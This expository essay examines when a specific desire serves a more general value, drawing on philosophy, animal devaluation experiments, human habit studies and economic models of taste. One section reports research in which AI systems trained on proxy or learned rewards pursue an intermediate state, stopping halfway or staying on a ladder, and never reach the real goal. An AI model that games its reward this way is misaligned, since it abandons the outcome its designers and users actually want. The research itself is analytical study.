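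Realizer desires can fail this test because they don't depend on a belief about causes. No medical discovery could show Ellen that running isn't a way of being active. But a realizer desire can still rest on a mistake about what counts as an instance of the general value. A man who plays chess because he wants to take part in a sport might give it up if somebody persuaded him that chess isn't a sport.

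### A number for running itself

People can replace a mere means with anything that works equally well. The tester has to rate the alternatives by the general values before offering them to Ellen. If "equally good" just meant "good enough for Ellen to accept", the second condition would be true by definition.

Suppose that Ellen cares about her health and about being outdoors, and that a unit of health is worth 3 to her and a unit of being outdoors 2. As in Lancaster's model of goods as bundles of characteristics, the value of an option is the sum of what its characteristics are worth. To allow for the possibility that she also wants a thing for itself, the formula needs one more term:

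V(x) = 3 × health(x) + 2 × outdoors(x) + r(x)

The term r(x) is a residual, the part of the option's value to her that the listed characteristics leave out.

| Option | Health | Outdoors | Value of the characteristics | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 6 | 7 | 18 + 14 = 32 | 5 | 37 |
| Cycling | 6 | 7 | 18 + 14 = 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Swimming in a lake | 8 | 6 | 24 + 12 = 36 | 0 | 36 |

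If the residual for running were zero, Ellen would be just as happy to cycle and happier to swim. With a residual of 5 she keeps running, although swimming would serve her two general values better. The tester can measure the residual by improving one of the alternatives until she likes it as much as running. Cycling would need 2.5 more units of being outdoors, which are worth 5. Real answers would be much less exact, because the weights people give to attributes vary with how researchers ask.

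Ellen's choices don't establish that she wants to run partly for the sake of running, because the tester may have left out another value. Perhaps she likes to be alone but would have to cycle or swim with a club. If running offers 8 units of solitude, the other two options offer 3 each, and each unit is worth 1, then running is worth 40, cycling 35 and swimming 39, with no residual at all. Running is still ahead of cycling by 5 and of swimming by 1, so Ellen will make the same choices among the three, and cycling will need the same improvement to match running.

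A new option can separate the two explanations. If Ellen wants solitude, a bicycle ride on her own is worth 32 + 8 = 40, as much as a run. If she wants to run for its own sake, the solitary ride is still worth 5 less than a run. But if she turns down the solitary ride, the tester has ruled out only solitude. She may like the rhythm of her feet, the familiar route, or not having to look after a bicycle. The tester can rule these out one at a time but can never be sure of having thought of all of them.

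No formula can solve this problem, because wanting a thing for itself produces the same totals as wanting a characteristic that nothing else has. For example, the tester could add a characteristic called "being a run", give running one unit of it and everything else none, and assign it a weight of 5. The totals would be the same as with the residual.

A residual that remains after testing many well-chosen alternatives is still good evidence that Ellen wants to run for its own sake, just as a scientific theory gains support when attempts to refute it fail. A residual of zero is no more conclusive. Ellen may give running 5 points for its own sake and subtract 5 for sore knees, which the tester also forgot to list. The two would cancel out, and she would take up cycling without complaint.

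### After a month of swimming

People often accept a substitute but still want the original, like the students who ate cheap chocolate and then took more of the better kind. The third condition therefore requires the alternative to end the desire for the original.

Many philosophers since Plato have thought that people cannot desire what they already have. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call this the "death of desire" principle and give the example of wanting to climb Mount Etna, a desire that ends when the climber reaches the summit. If the principle is right and Ellen wanted to run only for her health, she should no longer want to run once she gets her health from swimming.

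But people don't achieve health once and for all, as they might reach a summit. Ellen will still need it tomorrow, so if her desire to run returns the next morning, that doesn't show that swimming failed. Lauria and Deonna also note that some philosophers reject the principle. A happily married woman, for example, seems to want to be married, and it would be odd to say that she stopped wanting it at the wedding.

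A better test therefore keeps supplying the alternative and offers the original later. Ellen could swim every morning for a month and then, on a day when she was rested, choose between a swim and a run. She would need to be rested because swimming tires her, and tiredness would put her off running even if swimming had given her nothing she wanted. If she chose the swim, that would fit the idea that running had been one of several ways to look after her health. But she could also have grown fond of the lake over the month, in which case the test would have measured her new tastes.

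### Values that hold whatever happens

The fourth condition comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), he called a value judgment basic if the person would hold it in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic if she would give it up in some. In a later book, he imagined someone who judges that a rise in national income makes a country better off. That person might well withdraw the judgment if asked whether it would still hold if the poor had become much poorer, which would show that it was non-basic.

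In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin recalls that Sen opposed a view many economists take for granted, that people can discuss facts and mathematics rationally but not values. If a judgment is non-basic, two people who disagree about it can at least discuss the facts it depends on.

Ellen might judge that being active is good. Would she still think so if exercise shortened people's lives? If not, that judgment is not basic for her, and the tester can ask about health instead. Would it be good to have a perfectly healthy body but never wake from a coma? If she answers no again, she values health for what it lets her do or feel. Each question moves the enquiry to a more general value. Sen pointed out that a single case can show that a judgment is non-basic, but no number of cases can show that it is basic, because the next one might make her give it up.

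The tester should ask whether health would still count for something, not whether Ellen would choose it. Ellen would ruin her health to save her child, but this doesn't mean that her health matters only in some circumstances. Yudkowsky discusses someone who wants to save his sister's life for its own sake but would let her die if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would still value her life, but something else would matter more. Sen made a related distinction between compulsive judgments, which commit a person to acting on them, and non-compulsive ones, which leave room for other considerations.

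The answers may also be wrong. Healthy people expect life on dialysis to be much worse than patients report, and we have little reason to think anyone is better at imagining a world in which exercise kills people.

This condition is too strict as a test of the link between running and health. Ellen can run for the sake of her health even if she wants health for the sake of something else. The condition is more useful for finding out whether a general value is also terminal. *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (Perrine, 2023) uses "basic" differently. Something can be valuable as an end because of its connection to other valuable things, but Perrine calls its value basic only if it doesn't depend on any such connection. On this account, running could be valuable as an end but not basically so, if it is valuable because it is a way of being active.

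### People nobody can replace

A man wants to spend the evening with his wife. He values company, kindness and humour. A stranger might offer as much of all three, but he would not accept the stranger as an equal substitute. This is hard to explain if desires for particular people are instances of general values.

A theorist could make the totals match his preference by giving the wife a very large residual, but this would only restate that he wants her and nobody else. The theorist could instead add shared history to the list of characteristics, since no stranger has been married to him for thirty years. This is more plausible, because love usually grows with shared history. But if history were just another characteristic to add up, a kind and funny friend he has known for forty years could be worth more to him than his wife.

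Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* suggests a better answer, though the paper is about well-being. Desires can differ in their targets, the people for whose sake someone has them. A parent might want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. If the man wants his wife to have a good evening for her sake, a stranger's good evening doesn't satisfy his desire, however kind and funny the stranger is, because it doesn't benefit his wife.

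That explains his concern for her, but it doesn't fully explain why he wanted her company for his own pleasure. The general value does seem to play some part in that. After a wife's death, friends can relieve a widower's loneliness without relieving his grief. His desire for her company was partly a desire for company, which others can supply, but it was also partly a desire for her in particular. The second condition gives the right result in this case, because his refusal of the stranger shows that he didn't want his wife merely as one source of company among others.

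### Several values at once

A person can want one thing for several reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a father who wants his son to do well both for the son's sake and because he would lose sleep if the son were doing badly. A person who corrects one belief behind a desire may therefore still have enough other reasons to keep the desire.

Ellen's numbers show how misleading this can be. If her doctor convinces her that no exercise will improve her health, every option loses the value it got from health. Running falls from 37 to 19, cycling from 32 to 14 and swimming from 36 to 12. If an extra hour in bed is worth 15 to her, she will keep running. But if she had no special love of running, running would be worth only 14, and she would stay in bed. Health contributed 18 to the value of running in both cases, but she stops exercising only in the second.

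Asking how much weaker the desire has become is more informative. According to the encyclopedia, a rational person's instrumental or realizer desire is stronger the more she cares about the further end and the more she thinks the desired thing would do to bring it about. If Ellen used to run in heavy rain and now goes out only when it is dry, health was probably one of her reasons. Substitutes also have to come in sets. A pill with 6 units of health and a walk with 7 units of being outdoors would together give her the 32 that running provides, but neither alone would replace it.

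A single action may fit more than one general value. Arpaly and Schroeder praise Huckleberry Finn for protecting Jim from the slave-catchers, assuming that Huck wants everyone to be treated with respect. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *In Praise of Desire*, points out that Huck might simply want never to turn in a friend. Both desires would lead him to protect Jim, but they would lead to different actions if a friend were planning something terrible, or if the runaway were a stranger. Similarly, Ellen's morning runs can't show whether she values health or activity. It would help to know whether she would still run if a pill kept her healthy without exercise.

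### Values that fit any behaviour

If the general value is vague enough, any desire counts as an instance of it. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that everyone is selfish and that a mother helps her son only because it makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the way of a truck, which won't make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice more than the alternatives.

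In Yudkowsky's terms, the philosopher has switched from utility to expected utility. He first made a claim about outcomes: people want only pleasant states of their own minds. The mother's death is evidence against that, so he then claimed only that she took the action she valued most. In this simple model everyone always does that, so we can't learn from it which outcomes she wanted. Broome's emptiness problem arises in the same way when theorists redescribe options too freely.

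An explanation that appeals to a general value should state in advance what that value rules out. If Ellen runs only for her health, she should be content with a pill that provides the same health benefits, and she should stop if running damages her heart. If she runs only to be active, she should refuse the pill but accept a bicycle. The claim that she runs for the sake of a good life predicts nothing until someone specifies what that life includes. If Ellen says it includes an hour of hard effort alone, the claim predicts that she would accept a rowing machine in an empty room as a substitute for running, but not a walk with friends.

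We can also easily attribute desires to people that have no effect on them. Dealy, who wants a new car, argues that he also wants a new car and an even number of hairs on his head, because that would give him the car. But he wouldn't be disappointed to get the car and have an odd number of hairs. Dealy calls such a desire idle. A general desire may be idle too. Ellen wants to run, and running is a way of being active, so someone might infer that she wants to do something active. But if she injures her ankle and shows no interest in any other sport, that general desire was not what motivated her to run.

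### Ends that grow out of means

All this assumes that the general value comes first and the specific desire follows from it. In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz described ends that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. He called them maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery. For example, a student who wants a career she cares about can have one only by coming to care about some particular work, such as medicine, for its own sake. Law might have suited her just as well before she chose, but ten years later it would not.

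Ellen might have retired and wanted something to get up for. A choir would have been enough, but she took up running. At first the residual for running was zero, and after a year it was 5. A tester who offered her the choir at the start would correctly conclude that running was a replaceable means, and one who offered it a year later would correctly conclude that she wanted to run for its own sake. She needed this change to achieve her original aim, because someone who would drop running for a choir on any given morning has not found something to get up for.

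A desire can therefore be an instance of a general value at one time and not at another, so anyone who claims that it is one needs to say when. A desire's history can't establish what the person wants now, but it does help predict what she will do if she has to stop acting on the desire. If Ellen's knees give out, she may look for another activity to get up for, though at first it will mean less to her than running did.

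Some writers even doubt that people have a fixed set of terminal values. On their view, people develop strategies to achieve their early aims, and these strategies become aims that lead to further strategies. If so, it would be better to describe which of a person's goals can override others, and which she could most easily replace, than to divide them into means and ends. The second condition already measures, by degrees, how easily a person would replace one goal with another, so a tester could accept this view and change very little.

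But hardening is far from universal. Many people work at a job for decades without coming to love it, and others love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose. Rival theories of reward try to explain why. People can also be wrong about means and ends in different ways. If spinach turns out to have no health benefits, someone who eats it only for their health has been making a mistake, while someone who likes the taste has not.

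## What happens to a desire when its purpose is removed

If Ellen kept running after learning that it did nothing for her health, she might have come to love it, or running might have become a habit, an action that a familiar situation triggers regardless of what the person expects to gain. Because rats can't report how an action feels, as Ellen can, psychologists who study them make the action's outcome worthless and watch whether the rats keep doing it.

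### Spoiling the food

This method is called devaluation, and Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard version. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less appealing while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it sick after eating them. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

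The rat gets no food during the test, so it can't learn then that pressing brings something nasty. It has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. If it presses less than a rat whose pellets weren't spoiled, it must have been pressing for the food.

Continued pressing is harder to interpret. It may be a habit, but the rat may also never have learned what the lever brings, or the treatment may not have put it off the pellets. Experimenters can check the last possibility by offering the rat pellets and seeing whether it eats them.

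In an experiment Adams reported in 1982, some rats earned 100 pellets by pressing and others earned 500 before he made the pellets sickening. The rats with less practice then pressed less, while those with more practice pressed about as often as rats whose pellets were still good. De Wit and colleagues mention later experiments that limit this result. Rats that had a choice between two actions during training still pressed for the sake of the food after a great deal of practice. Habits also formed more readily when food became available only after an interval, so that pressing faster earned little extra.

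### A rat may have to taste the food first

Even a rat that is pressing a lever for food may fail to adjust when its appetite changes. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that the rat often has to eat the food in its new state of appetite first. They called this incentive learning. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. When he later made some of them hungry and tested them without giving them food, they pressed no more than the others. Hunger increased pressing only in rats that had already eaten the new food while hungry.

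Thirst works in a similar way. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. Experimenters then made them thirsty instead. The rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already drunk some while thirsty.

So a rat that keeps pressing the lever after a big meal may be doing so because it still values the food as much as when it last ate some, rather than out of habit. Feeding the rat the same pellets it works for until it is full avoids this problem, because it then learns how much it values them on a full stomach.

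### Water saltier than the sea

Experiments with salt gave a very different result. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they seek it out when they are short of sodium. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats licked less than usual when they tasted a salty solution, and the activity of their dopamine cells fell below normal. After losing sodium, they licked eagerly, and those cells responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar.

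In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported a more surprising finding about signals for salt. In their experiment, a lever slid into the cage just before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea entered the rat's mouth. The rats could neither cause nor prevent the squirt, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make them short of sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

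An earlier experiment found the same reversal in the brain. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that heard one tone before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, another before sugar water, and a third before nothing. At first, cells in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in motivation, fired strongly only at the tone for sugar. After the rats lost sodium, the region responded at least as strongly to the tone for salt as to the tone for sugar, before the rats had tasted any salt in that state. The response to the other two tones did not rise.

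A stored value cannot explain this. Suppose a rat keeps an estimate of how good or bad the outcome of each tone is, and revises it only when the outcome is better or worse than expected. Every squirt of salt has been unpleasant, so the estimate for the salt tone is negative. When the rat loses sodium overnight, it gets no new squirt to learn from, so it should still avoid the signal on the first test.

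Zhang and colleagues therefore let the state of the body adjust the learned value at the moment the signal appears. They give two versions of the equation:

value now = κ × r + γV

value now = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the signal predicts, V is the stored value of whatever follows, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. κ represents the body's state. It is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, higher if the animal has a greater appetite for that reward, and lower if it has less. When κ is 1, both versions give the ordinary stored value.

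Suppose the salt has a learned value of −2, nothing follows it, and κ rises to 20. The first version multiplies the value by κ, giving 20 × −2 = −40, which would make the rat avoid the signal even more. The second version adds the natural logarithm of κ, which is about 3, giving −2 + 3 = 1, so the rat approaches. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication for rewards that become more or less attractive, and addition for those that change from bad to good or from good to bad.

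They could have reversed the sign of the rewards by letting κ be negative, but this would also have reversed their order. If three solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the worst solution becomes the best. Adding 4 instead gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order the same. They consider this more realistic.

The equation describes the reversal better than it explains it. Nobody measured κ separately, and the choice between adding and multiplying depends on whether the value changed sign, which is part of what a theory should predict. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) also discusses conflicting evidence from Cone and colleagues, who recorded dopamine cells in rats that had learned a signal for salt while they had plenty of sodium. After the rats lost sodium, the cells responded to the salt itself but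 not to the signal, as if the rats had never learned what the signal meant. Dopamine cells and the ventral pallidum may behave differently, but the result makes it harder to claim that a new need changes the value of a signal throughout the brain.

Salt may also be a special case, since few foods change from repulsive to attractive when the body runs short of them. Still, these experiments and those on lever pressing are consistent if an animal has at least two ways of valuing things. A new need can immediately change how strongly a signal attracts the animal, while the actions it has learned for getting the reward may not change until it has tried the reward again.

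### Wanting a drug without enjoying it

Berridge thinks the attraction of a signal can also outlast the pleasure it once led to. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he separates "wanting", the pull of a reward and its signals, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer tried to eat, but they still made their usual facial expressions of pleasure when experimenters put sugar in their mouths. According to Berridge, repeated use of addictive drugs can make the dopamine system overreact to drug-related signals for years, so an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

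Some patients with Parkinson's disease provide evidence that does not depend on a history of drug use. At least 15 per cent of these patients who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping. Berridge reports that they don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and that the compulsions typically fade when doctors reduce the dose.

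Such a craving would survive devaluation for a different reason than a habit would. A habitual smoker may light a cigarette without noticing, while an addict may be aware of little except wanting one.

### Five attempts to create a habit

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that a few days of practice alone could make a habit in people, as practice had in Adams's rats. In their study, 31 people pressed keys for snacks inside a brain scanner. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten to excess, while those who had trained for one day cut back.

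De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. In the last two, they copied Tricomi's procedure closely but without the scanner.

| People | What they worked for | How it lost its value | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | The experimenter disconnected one wrist | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
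| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | The experimenter removed one earphone | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| 43 | Coins worth points | Some coins now cost points | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | People had free access to one snack | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

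People responded less for the outcome that had lost its value in all five experiments, and more practice did not reliably make them less flexible. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if practice made no difference to flexibility as if it did. The results were less clear in the noise experiment, where people with 48 trials per signal adjusted less than those with 4, but people with 96 adjusted about as well as those with 4.

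These results don't mean that people have no habits. Even 11,400 presses over three days may be too few to form one, since participants in one diary study took 66 days on average, with a range of 18 to 254. People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time to think. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control over it. They therefore question whether continued responding in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder is a sign of unusually strong habits, as earlier researchers had concluded.

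### Had the snacks lost their value?

Other researchers also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but they noticed that many people kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of training. Pool and colleagues, and later Gera and colleagues, suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days add nothing.

A simpler explanation is that people still wanted the snack. Nobody made them eat what they earned in the test, so someone full of M&Ms could sensibly go on collecting them for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by using money in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They had 107 students in Málaga press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which increased the students' pay. Some students trained for one day and others for three. The experimenters then announced a crisis in which either diamonds or gold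 bars would reduce the students' pay, and tested them without showing any rewards.

Practice again made no reliable difference to how far people adjusted. The researchers also used a statistical method to group people by their behaviour. It put 71 of the 107 (66 per cent) in a group that clearly cut back on the costly item, and many of the others cut back a little. If practice was building habits, this group should have been smaller after three days than after one, but it was larger, with 40 of 52 people after three days and 31 of 55 after one.

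Before the test, the students had rated how pleasant they found each item. Those who saw less difference between the costly item and the good one also changed their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, in the data from Pool's and Gera's groups. Some people who seemed to be acting out of habit were therefore probably working for something they still liked, or had misunderstood the announcement. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. They are a good reason to check whether devaluation worked on each person, but weaker evidence that all the apparent habits can be explained this way.

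### The time it takes to change

A habit might slow people down even if they can overcome it. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which people fed cookies to one of two aliens. For each cookie, the right alien gave 100 points in gold or diamonds, and the wrong one gave a coin worth 5 points. Players had 600 milliseconds to respond, and over three days some cookies appeared much more often than others. The researchers then made gold or diamonds worthless, so for some cookies players had to switch to the alien that gave the coin.

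Among the 28 people whose brain scans the researchers analysed, switching caused a larger slowdown for the cookies they had practised most. But they had also been faster and more accurate with those cookies during training, and much of the slowdown was the loss of this advantage. The researchers acknowledge that this falls short of the usual standard for rats, under which animals with more practice must do worse after the change than those with less.

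The scans linked well-practised responses to the posterior putamen, an area deep in the brain that earlier studies had connected with habits. People with more activity there during training tended to take longer to switch later, with a correlation of 0.48. However, none of the correlations with brain activity remained statistically significant after correction for the number of areas tested.

In a second experiment, the researchers used magnetic pulses intended to dampen the left premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. The 25 people in the analysis also had a sham session, at least a week before or after the real one. They were more accurate after the real pulses, but for all cookies, both in training and after the change. The pulses could have weakened habits or improved attention, so the experiment doesn't show that this area controls habits in particular.

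### The sailor who became a banker

A person can have a habit without wanting what it leads to. A woman who sets off for her old office out of habit turns round when she notices, and she doesn't feel she has missed anything. But if Ellen would be disappointed to miss a run that she knows does nothing for her health, she wants to run, rather than just having a habit of running.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that motives can become independent of the needs that first produced them, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples was a man who went to sea to earn a living and still longed for the sea after he had become a wealthy banker. Allport thought the man's love of the sea had begun as a means and become a motive in its own right. He later distinguished repetition, as in routines and addictions, from interests and values that have become part of who a person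 is.

Jobs offer a rough test of this idea, because people with enough money don't need wages. In 1955 Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80 per cent of 401 employed American men said they would keep working if they inherited enough to live on comfortably. People who receive real windfalls seem to behave similarly. In 2004 Richard Arvey and colleagues reported that most of the 117 lottery winners they surveyed had kept working.

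But a job can lose one purpose and keep others. People most often told Morse and Weiss that they would keep working to stay occupied, and a hobby might also keep them occupied. Allport's banker may miss the open air, the company, or being young. If a fishing club would satisfy him just as well, he still wants the sea as a means, but to a different purpose. As with Ellen and the solitary bicycle ride, a researcher could not rule out every other purpose.

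David McClelland suggested in 1942 that a motive that looks independent of its original purpose may just be fading slowly. Learned behaviour often takes a long time to fade after its rewards stop, especially if the rewards were irregular. This explanation fits a former sailor who keeps checking the tide tables for a few months better than one who still dreams of ships after thirty years in a bank.

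### When an activity merges with its goal

Allport described how motives can become independent but said less about when this happens. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues extended goal-systems theory in 2018 to explain when it does. On their account, people do an activity for its own sake to the extent that it has fused with its goal, so that doing it feels like reaching the goal. Fusion should be stronger when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when they resemble each other, when the activity serves only that goal, and when the goal follows immediately.

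Kaitlin Woolley and Fishbach found, also in 2018, that people who received a bonus for a task sooner were more motivated to do it for its own sake than people who received it later. The earlier bonus made the task more enjoyable but did not make people think the task's outcome mattered more. A runner who feels cheerful as soon as she sets off should therefore come to love running sooner than one who runs only to avoid heart disease at seventy.

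Rewards can also have the opposite effect. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which they already liked doing. A week or two later, when nobody was offering a certificate, these children spent 8.6 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7 per cent for children who had never received one and 18.1 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise. Adding a purpose and then removing it had left the children less interested in drawing than they would otherwise have been. On the fusion theory, the certificate was a separate goal that came after the drawing, so it could make drawing seem like only a means to an end.

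The rival explanation applies here too, since an early bonus may make people cheerful, and they may carry on because they expect the task to keep them cheerful. The task would then still have a purpose. The theory can also seem to be no more than the claim that people do things for their own sake when they enjoy them. Its predictions about timing and the number of goals are more informative, because a researcher can vary both without first asking whether anyone enjoys the task.

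Devaluation could help distinguish fusion from functional autonomy. If Ellen's running has fused with her wish to be healthy, running feels to her like being healthy, so she should lose interest in it if she stops caring about her health. If running has become independent of that wish, she should run as gladly as before. The experimenter would have to change how much she cares about health without changing whatever else she gets from running, which is much harder than spoiling a rat's pellets.

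### The machine that stopped halfway

Wanting a means for its own sake does the banker little harm, but it can be disastrous for a system that pursues its goals very efficiently. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she likes them, it will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

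To show how much damage such a mistake can do, they describe a machine that moves between three places. It earns nothing at the start, loses 1 point for each step it spends at the halfway point, and earns a large reward, M, at the goal. From the halfway point it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the start. Leaving the start is slow because each attempt succeeds only with a small probability, ε.

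Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full lap takes 102 steps on average: 100 at the start, one halfway and one at the goal. The machine earns 100 − 1 = 99 points per lap, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do. The general formula for this maximum is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) points per step. The worst it can do is stay at the halfway point forever and lose 1 point per step.

Now suppose its designer gives it 5 points for each step it spends at the halfway point, because getting there is a sign of progress. A full lap then earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying halfway earns 5 per step. A machine that maximises its score will therefore stop halfway and never reach the goal again, losing 1 point per step by the designer's real aims.

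The machine still stops halfway if the designer makes an even smaller mistake. With these numbers, counting the rewards to come, being halfway is worth about 97 points more than being at the start, because the goal is only one step away. If the designer's measure is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent this longer-term value, the halfway point scores 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9 per step, while a full lap scores about 1.0 per step.

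Learning from people's choices can produce this mixture without anyone intending it. A common method for teaching machines what people want assumes that people choose between two sequences of events by adding up the rewards in each. But people also consider where each sequence leaves them, as Alice does if she thinks about her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the machine learns only from comparisons between single steps, it will learn the whole long-term value of each place as if it were the immediate reward. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of immediate reward and long-term value.

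In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to fetching a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a program with rewards learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The program was getting exactly the outcome it had learned to value, so its behavior differed from a habit, which continues regardless of its outcome. An observer might still mistake it for a habit, because the program would presumably stay on the ladder even if the key became worthless.

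The proof that a slight mixture is enough covers only the three-place example, and the danger depends on how rarely the machine can reach the goal. If each attempt to leave the start succeeds half the time, a lap takes four steps on average. With the same 5 points for being halfway, a lap earns 105 points, or about 26 per step, so the machine keeps going to the goal. Rewarding a means can also be useful, because it helps a learner find the goal sooner. Biologists often explain the desires for food and play this way, since both seem to be built in but contribute only indirectly to survival and reproduction.

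## Competing accounts of how values are learned

Many theories of how people come to want things start from one rule for learning from rewards. Computer scientists call it temporal-difference learning, because the learner compares its estimates from one moment to the next. It stores a value V(s) for each situation s, which is its estimate of how much reward will follow. When the learner moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, the error in its estimate is

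δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and it adds some or all of this error to V(s). Fuller versions also discount V(s′).

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. At first the sound has a value of 0. The cheese brings a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the mouse adds the whole error to the sound's value, the sound is now worth 1. When the cheese arrives as expected the next time, the error is 0 and the mouse learns nothing. If one day the cheese fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the sound's value returns to 0. A mouse that adds only half of each error learns more slowly, and values the sound at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after the first three pieces of cheese.

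Now suppose the sound is worth 1, and a light starts to come on before it. The light brings no cheese, but it leads to the sound, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and the light gains value too. In this way, value can spread backwards to things only distantly connected to food. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of dopamine cells matches this error.

The rule doesn't define r. When a program learns to play a video game, its programmers supply r, usually as points. People receive no such points for eating an apple or hugging a friend. The taste and the warmth are sensations like any others, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox.

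De Font-Reaulx adds that r has two roles in the theory. It is the signal that corrects the learner's estimates, so in people it should be simple enough to be innate. It is also what the learner is trying to get. Cheese might fill both roles for a mouse. But when a woman spends thirty years trying to prove a theorem, it is hard to see how an innate signal could detect a proof, and she doesn't seem to be working to get a signal in her brain.

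### Tastes that never change

Stigler and Becker, the economists who explained changing fashions by a constant wish for distinction, avoid the problem because, in their account, people don't learn what to value. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. In this account, people use things they buy, their time and their skills to make the "commodities" they value, such as prestige or the appreciation of music. Learning changes only how much money and time each commodity takes.

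People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Suppose a woman's time is worth £12 an hour. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, so a unit costs her £12. After some years of practice she gets three units an hour, so each costs £4. She now "buys" more appreciation for the same reason she would buy more coffee if its price fell. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose makes future euphoria more expensive. A user who won't settle for much less euphoria has to take more and more of the drug.

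A habit of buying from the same shop can be sensible, because looking for a better deal takes time. If a search takes time worth C, the item costs p, and the price a shopper pays rises by a proportion g with each purchase after a search, then Stigler and Becker's model implies that she should search once every √(2C ÷ gp) purchases. If the search takes £4 worth of her time, the item costs £5 and the price rises by 0.4 per cent per purchase, she should search once every √(8 ÷ 0.02) = 20 purchases, and somebody who saw only the other 19 might think she was loyal to the shop.

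On this account, when the world changes permanently, older people should change their behaviour less than young people, even if both want the same things. Older people have more invested in the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. The account also implies that anything that produces the same commodity should be an acceptable substitute, however different it looks. For example, if customers want prestige, the only designer of a certain kind of jewellery still competes with furs, large cars and elaborate parties.

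One objection is that a theorist can always invent a hidden cost to explain a change of behaviour. Stigler and Becker admit that their explanation of fashion, in which people want new things for their style, sounds somewhat circular. They reply that explanations based on prices and incomes are more restrictive than those based on tastes, because people have to buy less of something when its price rises, whereas a change of taste can explain anything. This is a good reply when the cost is measurable. An economist can find out what an hour of a listener's time is worth, but if the only evidence that the listener has become better at listening is that she listens more, the explanation is no more restrictive than a change of taste.

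Stigler and Becker also note that fixed tastes, applied consistently, would rule out caring less about the future just because it is later. That is hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam office workers who ordered fruit for the following week but took chocolate when the week came. Assuming that tastes are fixed also doesn't explain where they come from. Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

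### A few innate rewards

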